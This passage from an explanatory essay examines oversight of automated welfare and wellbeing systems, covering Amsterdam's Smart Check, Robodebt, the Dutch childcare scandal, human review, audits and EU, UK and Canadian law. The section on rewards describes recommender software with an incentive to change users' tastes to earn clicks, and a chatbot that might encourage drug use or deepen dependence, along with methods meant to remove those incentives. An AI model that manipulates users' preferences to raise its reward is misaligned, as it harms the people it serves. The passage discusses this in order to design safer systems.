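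The simulations also suggest that simpler software can perform just as well. A single model for everyone produced an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing, compared with 69.4 when each person had a separate model. The difference is tiny, but a shared model is much easier to inspect. With only 140 decisions per person, each separate model had little data to learn from, so the result might not hold for a system that follows people for years.

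If people's answers change after an update, the cause may be the update or something else, such as a cold winter. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a way to tell in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. For some cases, the software ignores its model and gives preset predictions, such as "high risk" for people under 80 and "low risk" for everyone else. It swaps the two predictions each time a fixed number of cases has passed. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets a particular prediction, the predictions are probably responsible, because the weather wouldn't change in step with the swaps.

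The method worked well on artificial data and on existing datasets with added feedback. But it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs that had no feedback. Each run also used 100,000 cases, and the invented city would have to text everyone for five months to collect that many. The method also involves giving people predictions that staff know may be wrong, which might be acceptable for choosing between two texts but not for deciding who gets urgent care.

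### Amsterdam's Smart Check and the decision to stop

Organisations find it hard to abandon a system after spending years on it, so they should decide in advance what would make them stop. Amsterdam had to make that decision about Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of errors.

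In designing its welfare model, Amsterdam took more care than Rotterdam had. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a model that used 15 characteristics, excluded gender, nationality and age, and showed staff what had raised a score. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, sets out a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision. The city also tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and measured its caseworkers' bias.

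The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged and so exposed to a needless investigation. In tests that Lighthouse Reports designed and the city ran on its own data, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by this measure. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which made it unfair to Dutch applicants by that measure.

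To correct the bias, staff reweighted the training data for applicants whose applications had needed investigating, giving more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model and found that it was biased in the opposite direction.

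| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in live use | Dutch | Women |

In the live trial, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Chance may explain some of that gap. Suppose half the applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If the model were unbiased, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six.

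Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better at choosing which applications to investigate. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone, it could have compared them directly with the model.

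In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the trial because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, which was one of its conditions. Some of the team had wanted about another year. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped the system would save €2.4 million a year.

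Amsterdam deserves credit for stopping, and knowing beforehand that uncorrected bias would end the project probably helped. But no trial can prove that a model doesn't discriminate, so a usable stopping rule needs a numerical threshold. For example, the city could have agreed to stop unless a trial on 5,000 applications, half from men and half from women, ruled out a gap of three percentage points between the shares of men and women wrongly flagged. A model that wrongly flagged 10% of each sex would pass almost nine times out of ten. The rule should also specify who decides whether to stop. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for the project to end because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response and carried on.

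When Amsterdam stopped its system, it went back to caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch people, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this too was a decision. A stopping rule should therefore specify the system's replacement, and the council should test that replacement in the same way.

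### Rewards that ignore changes in taste

The controls described so far don't remove the software's incentive to change what people want. In the gardening example, a feed could earn more clicks in the long run by teaching a user to enjoy political arguments. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for doing so. The paper calls preferences "delicate" because it is hard to say what a person's preferences should be and easy to manipulate them. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that come from changing something delicate.

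One way to do this is to calculate the reward as if the user's tastes had stayed the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, arguments beat gardening by 132 to 100 only because the gardener's monthly clicks on them rose from 6 to 14. If the software calculates as though her tastes never change, arguments are worth only

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60

and it keeps showing her gardening. If she came to like arguments for some other reason, the software could respond and show her more of them.

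Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who became more interested in whatever a recommender showed them. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them. The method is safe only if such side effects are harmless, which is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments also can't isolate the effects that work through preferences, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people's tastes would otherwise have developed.

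Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, criticise approaches that only remove the incentive, because such systems can still push users in bad directions. They would predict how a recommender will change people's tastes before anyone uses it, then penalise changes that go too far from ones that seem safe. For each post, the penalty is

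engagement with the user's new tastes − engagement with "safe" tastes

The safe tastes might be the ones the user would have developed by seeing random posts. If the gardener's safe tastes are her original ones, the penalty for arguments is 14 − 6 = 8 clicks a month from the second month on. Subtracting the full penalty reduces the value of arguments from 132 to 60, the same as before. If an engineer subtracted less than about 44% of the penalty, arguments would still be worth more than gardening.

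In simulations, a recommender that planned ahead scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the present, which scored 40% worse than one with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues admit that the method will also penalise some harmless changes, because nobody can list every safe one. The method also depends on inferring tastes from clicks. Random posts are also a doubtful baseline, since they changed people's tastes in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

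Both methods would cause problems for a wellbeing system. The man who dreaded the lunch club came to love it because his preferences changed. Software that was not rewarded for his new enjoyment would leave him at home. The council could make an exception for lunch clubs, but it would then be deciding which preferences people ought to acquire, which is the judgement these methods were supposed to avoid.

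### Opting in and refusing

People can protect themselves if they have to agree to take part and can easily leave. Anderson and colleagues want their wellbeing mode to be optional partly because heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. The invented city could contact only residents who sign up, and let them leave by replying with one word. Its software should be unable to change that procedure or contact anyone who has left. But few people may join, as Xiamen and Wuhu found, and the loneliest may be among those who don't. A trial among volunteers also doesn't show how the system would affect other residents.

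Refusals distort the data as well. Suppose the city phones 1,000 residents every day. The calls raise life satisfaction by 0.2 points for 700 of them and lower it by 0.5 for the other 300, so the average effect is a loss of 0.01. If 200 of the unhappy residents leave and stop answering surveys, the average among the remaining 800 is

(700 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.5) / 800 ≈ 0.11

The software would record a benefit because the people it had annoyed had left. This error can grow as leaving becomes easier, so a council that judged the system only by the people who stayed would get better results by driving others away.

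As with ARMMAN's calls, a fair comparison would include everyone the council originally offered the calls, even those who refused. That requires some information about people who stopped the calls. The council could ask for separate permission to survey residents, so that someone could stop the calls but still answer a question twice a year. Some will refuse the survey too, and the council should respect their choice and report how many refused.

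The number of refusals is a useful warning but would be a bad target, because software penalized for refusals could avoid them by contacting only people who are too polite to say no. The people who oversee the system should therefore see the count, but it should not be part of the software's reward.

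## Appeals, human review, audits and law

A rising count of refusals helps residents only if somebody who can change the system sees it and acts. In welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, authorities continued despite years of clear warnings. Neither government was trying to improve wellbeing, but both countries had courts, an ombudsman and staff who objected, which is more outside oversight than most wellbeing programmes have.

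### How Robodebt invented debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme applied a simple rule and involved no machine learning. As the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the fortnightly average with the income the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If the person gave no explanation, the government treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment.

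Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so the average is right only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, she can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. The software would calculate

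average income = (13 × 1,500) / 26 = A$750 a fortnight

overpayment = (750 − 100) × 0.5 = A$325 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 325 = A$4,225

She reported her income honestly and owes nothing. Averaging was especially unlikely to be accurate for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry.

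According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Automation made this scale possible. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year by hand. The government expected the automated system to be able to send 20,000 notices a week.

### Warnings that changed nothing

| When | Warning | What the government did |
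|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers were concerned that averaging might not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income | Officials kept developing the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the law would have to change | The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings that Robodebt was unlawful | The department neither appealed nor stopped |
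| 2017 | Colleen Taylor, an employee, raised concerns internally | The scheme continued |
| November 2019 | A recipient's case reached the Federal Court | The government conceded that averaging was unlawful and stopped using it |

Carney's rulings should have ended the scheme, but few people heard about them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the first level of the tribunal held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have made the arguments public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out. The department instead accepted each defeat and kept applying the scheme to everyone else. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the official who ran the department's internal reviews had never read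 a key 2017 ruling.

In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the inquiry found at least 424 tribunal cases about income averaging. That is about one for every thousand people with a Robodebt. Every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, but a manager who estimated the error rate from lost appeals would have thought the scheme was 99.9% accurate.

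The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, was Australia's most powerful kind of public investigation. It found that averaging gave inaccurate results and was unlawful, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, quotes the commission's dismay that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had not presented "any hindrance" to the scheme. The ombudsman did investigate, but Beach notes that the commission found deception behind the resulting report, which a minister then used.

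The commission referred six people to the anti-corruption authorities. *Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison.

The government refunded the money it had taken and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a second, for another A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people will share it, and the scheme's total cost to the government will exceed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Ministers had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion. Most people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers bereaved people who became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt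 contributed. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026.

Robodebt's software kept calculating debts the same way despite evidence that earlier ones were wrong, but a system that learns from its results might not do better. If its target were money recovered, a false debt that someone paid would count as a success, and the system would select more people like them.

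### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

Much of the harm came from the law, which had no hardship clause and which the authority interpreted as requiring full repayment after even a small mistake, such as a missing signature. If a parent received €10,000 in benefits but failed to pay €500 of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have reclaimed €500. About 8,000 parents lost their benefits because of minor errors. If officials also labelled a parent as grossly negligent, she could not get the usual payment plan.

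A risk model helped decide whom officials would check. It was trained on past cases and used Dutch citizenship as an input, according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand, but the model's output didn't include the reasons for a score. A tip or an investigation could also start a case. In 2014, for example, the authority treated 317 clients of one childminding agency as fraudsters, although inspectors had found no evidence of fraud there. Almost all of these clients had dual nationality. The model therefore explains only part of the scandal, and its mistakes would have cost parents much less under a less harsh law.

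Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed with the strict interpretation. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 parents and recommended compensation, and one of the authority's own lawyers warned that it was acting wrongly. The Council of State did not change its position until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

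The Australian department ignored a tribunal that was right, whereas the Dutch court upheld the harsh rule, so even an authority that obeyed every judgment would have kept ruining families. Appeals can show whether a system follows the law, but they offer little protection if the law is unjust.

### When a person reviews the decision

Many laws require a person to check the output of automated systems. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that one flaw is that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. They tend to defer to software, or override it at the wrong moments. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk tool's predictions still made less accurate predictions than the tool alone, and were poor at judging how accurate the tool was.

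The other flaw is that human review makes a bad system look safe. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have to defend, then blame its mistakes on the employee who approved them. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the task and that their reviewers can catch its mistakes. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

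Careful reviewers can make decisions worse. Suppose they check 20,000 decisions a month, correct 60% of the wrong ones and overturn 5% of the right ones.

| Decisions wrong before review | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | Decisions wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (5%) | 600 | 950 | 1,350 |
| 4,000 (20%) | 2,400 | 800 | 2,400 |

Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

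*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that reviewers correct and *w* is the share of right decisions they overturn. It therefore helps most when the software is poor. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, though. Wrongly dropping a debt costs the government some money, while wrongly pursuing one can ruin a person's life. An agency could let reviewers cancel a penalty but not impose one, and their mistakes would then do much less harm to the people under review.

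Reviewers also do better when they have information the software doesn't. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike the Dutch officials, who had a high score with no explanation, these staff had the caller's account and the family's records.

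Robodebt suggests another reply to Green. The officials it replaced had sometimes used averaging too, but they investigated by hand, which limited how many people they could harm in a year. Checking 20,000 decisions for five minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 12 full-time staff. The cost of those staff is an argument for automation, but the need for them also limits how quickly a bad rule can affect more people.

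A reviewer must also be able to stop the system. An Australian welfare recipient with a brain injury kept getting calls about a debt while a tribunal reviewed it, even though staff had recorded that collection should pause. When her adviser complained, staff said a computer was making the calls and nobody could override it.

Checking individual decisions would still miss paternalistic drift. An employee of the invented city who reviewed one reminder to a widow would probably approve it. To see a problem, the employee would need to know that it was the widow's ninth reminder that month and that residents used to get two a month.

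### Who appeals, and what happens next

To appeal a decision, a person has to know about it, suspect that it was wrong and have the energy to fight it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, disadvantage, disability or distress left some people unable to respond to the Robodebt letters. Officials were supposed to mark vulnerable people's files so that they would be exempted or helped, but they did so inconsistently and the marks often expired.

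A wellbeing loop would get even fewer appeals. People who receive a debt notice at least know that something has happened to them, but a resident who gets no visit from a volunteer because of a low ranking may never know that the ranking exists. Few people would go to a tribunal over a text message. If the city received no appeals in a year, the system might have worked well, or people might not have noticed what it was doing.

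Appeals are still useful because they can prompt a wider check. Suppose one resident successfully complains that the software counted her hospital stay as a week of social contact. The city could correct her record and do nothing more, as the Australian department did with the cases it lost. Or it could check 100 random decisions about people who didn't complain. If reviewers who could recognise the mistake found none, the city could be 95% confident that the mistake affected fewer than about 3% of decisions. If they found 15, the city would know that the software was at fault and could suspend the faulty part.

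The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would turn appeals into feedback of this kind. It recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal or policy questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish those decisions. It also recommended that debt collection normally stop while someone disputes the debt. The commission wanted frontline staff to have a better way to report problems, which would have helped Colleen Taylor.

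Reform has been partial. A new tribunal has replaced the old one, and the government has revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body whose *Social Security Issues Paper* deals with benefit appeals. The commission had also asked the government to consider a general law on automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for one in March 2026 in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

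A council could go further and decide in advance which results would stop the software automatically. For example, a tribunal's decision against a rule could suspend that rule for everyone until a named official appealed the decision or changed the rule. If Australia had done this after Carney's first ruling, averaging would have stopped 32 months earlier. But one mistaken ruling could interrupt a useful programme, so the suspension should have a deadline and the appeal should be quick.

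### Audits of a moving target

An audit can find problems that nobody complains about, but it usually examines one version of a system. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one fault in a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% with monthly updates

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41% with weekly updates

An annual audit might catch such a fault only after it had affected people for months. Auditing every update would solve this, but software that updates itself every night would need 365 audits a year.

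Auditors can instead check limits that stay fixed while the software learns, such as the cap on messages per resident and the list of interventions it may use. They can then regularly examine results, including how much pressure the most heavily contacted residents face. This works only if the software can't change its own limits and someone keeps records that let auditors reconstruct past decisions, as the Oralytics team did.

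Public registers let residents and journalists find out that a system exists, what it does and who is responsible for it, so that they can question it. Amsterdam registered its welfare model, for example. But the agency that writes an entry can leave out important details. If Australia had registered Robodebt, the agency might have described the scheme as comparing reported income with tax records, without mentioning income averaging, which the Cabinet proposal also left out.

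The commission wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. A benefits lawyer could have spotted Robodebt's error from one line of arithmetic. A learning system's code would reveal less, because the system's behaviour also depends on the data it has collected, and an agency can't publish residents' answers about loneliness. Outside auditors would need confidential access to that data and the power to demand documents. The commission recommended such powers for the ombudsman and a legal duty on departments to help.

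### What the EU's AI Act covers

Three bans in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, matter for wellbeing systems and have applied since 2 February 2025. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe of changes made in 2026, confirms that the existing bans remain in force.

The first ban covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same effect. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users might break the first rule, although its developer could argue that nobody had made it manipulative on purpose. Either rule would be harder to apply to the invented city's reminders. Even if they wore people down, a court might not consider an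 unwanted afternoon at a lunch club significant harm.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personality and then treat them badly as a result. It applies only if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The city could probably rank residents by isolation to offer them visits, because it would be using the score to help them. Charging residents more for the bus because they skipped the lunch club would be much more likely to break the ban. A scheme that offers only rewards is harder to classify, since people with low scores are worse off only in comparison with those who get the rewards.

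The Act allows "high-risk" systems but regulates them more strictly. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them. Developers must test and document such systems, keep logs and make human oversight possible. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, adds that public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use one. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its launch, its developers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased results distort the data the system uses later.

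None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for public benefits and similar uses, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A council that launches a benefits system today could run it for more than three and a half years before these duties apply.

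The exemption for unchanged designs works badly for closed loops, because a system may revise its ranking rule every month without anyone changing its design. Similarly, after a formal assessment, the Act doesn't require a new one for changes the system learns if the developer planned and documented them in advance. This is sensible for small adjustments, since no company could repeat the assessment every night. But 40 planned adjustments could add up to a policy that no assessor would have approved.

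### Automated decisions and the SyRI ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and laws that contain suitable safeguards. The rule covers simple formulas as well as machine learning, so it would probably have applied to Robodebt if the scheme had run in the EU. The AI Act probably would not have applied, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

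Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Britain has instead loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, object and ask for a person to step in.

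Human rights law can reach further than either rule. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Campaign groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret and did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them, so neither they nor the court could check how the model worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and it did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

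A secret wellbeing score could fail for the same reason, even if officials used it only to offer help. But the ruling concerned one piece of legislation, and other Dutch systems stayed in use. Rotterdam, for example, kept using its fraud model until 2021.

### Canada's approach

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has regulated the federal government's automated decisions since 2019. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. The level depends partly on how the system could affect people's health or wellbeing, rights and finances, and on how long those effects would last. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as review by outside experts, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

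The directive has two advantages over the AI Act for the problems described here. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, so a Canadian Robodebt would need an assessment. It also takes into account how reversible an effect is, which distinguishes a text message from a debt. However, departments largely assess themselves, and the directive is an internal government policy with no fines. It also doesn't bind provinces, cities or companies, which are the most likely to run a wellbeing programme.

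### Loops that escape the rules

The table applies the European rules to five systems. These are likely readings, since courts have decided few cases of this kind.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Limited by Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about lunch clubs | Probably not | No, the effect of each text is too small |
| Ranking residents for volunteers' visits | Unclear, as visits may not be an essential service | Unclear |
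| Scoring benefit claims for fraud | Probably | Yes, if officials rely heavily on the score |
| A chatbot's wellbeing mode | Usually not | Usually not |
| Averaging income to claim debts | No, it probably isn't AI under the Act | Yes |

Most of the rules apply to one decision at a time, but a closed loop can harm people through many small decisions. Ninety texts in a month might distress a resident even if no single text significantly affects her. A chatbot might give reasonable advice every day and still gradually make its user more dependent on it. The bans on manipulation could cover such effects if they became serious enough, but someone would first have to recognize that the small decisions together caused the harm.

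Two other laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, which can include signs of depression, so a council would usually need explicit consent or a specific legal basis to collect it. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing and pay for independent audits. These requirements cover Facebook's feed, but not the invented city or a small wellbeing app.

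### The case against heavy oversight

Oversight can harm the people it is supposed to protect. On the earlier figures, delaying the city's visits by six months for an assessment would deprive residents of wellbeing worth about £2.3 million. A village charity that makes 20 visits a month would produce benefits worth about £26,000 a month, so a £50,000 assessment would cost nearly as much as two months of those benefits are worth. The charity might decide to keep its unaudited waiting list instead.

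The European Union accepted part of this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules, writing that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected". Privacy law can also obstruct checks for discrimination, because an organisation may need data on ethnicity or health that the law forbids it to use. The original Act made an exception that let developers of high-risk systems use such data, and the 2026 amendments extend it, under strict conditions, to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems.

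These figures assume that the visits work. If they don't, a delay doesn't harm residents and may save money. A council doesn't know at the start whether its programme will succeed, although supporters of light regulation often compare an assessment with a programme that does. The council could run a small randomised trial during the assessment, so that some residents get visits immediately and the council learns whether to offer them to the rest.

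Supporters can also point out that Robodebt broke existing laws, so more paperwork might not have prevented it. Australia had many oversight bodies, but none stopped the scheme when the first rulings went against it. A short rule requiring a response to each lost case might have achieved more than a long assessment before launch.

It makes sense to regulate a programme according to what it can do to people. A system that sends occasional texts, and stops when asked, could start after a brief check and a public notice. One that can reduce benefits, impose debts or send investigators to people's homes should need independent testing, a real right of appeal and someone with the power to halt it. A closed loop can start in the first category and move towards the second, as the lunch club programme did when it went from a text to a home visit and a more expensive bus pass. Regulators should therefore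 classify a system by the strongest action its software can take, even if it hasn't used it yet, and require a new decision before anyone adds another action.
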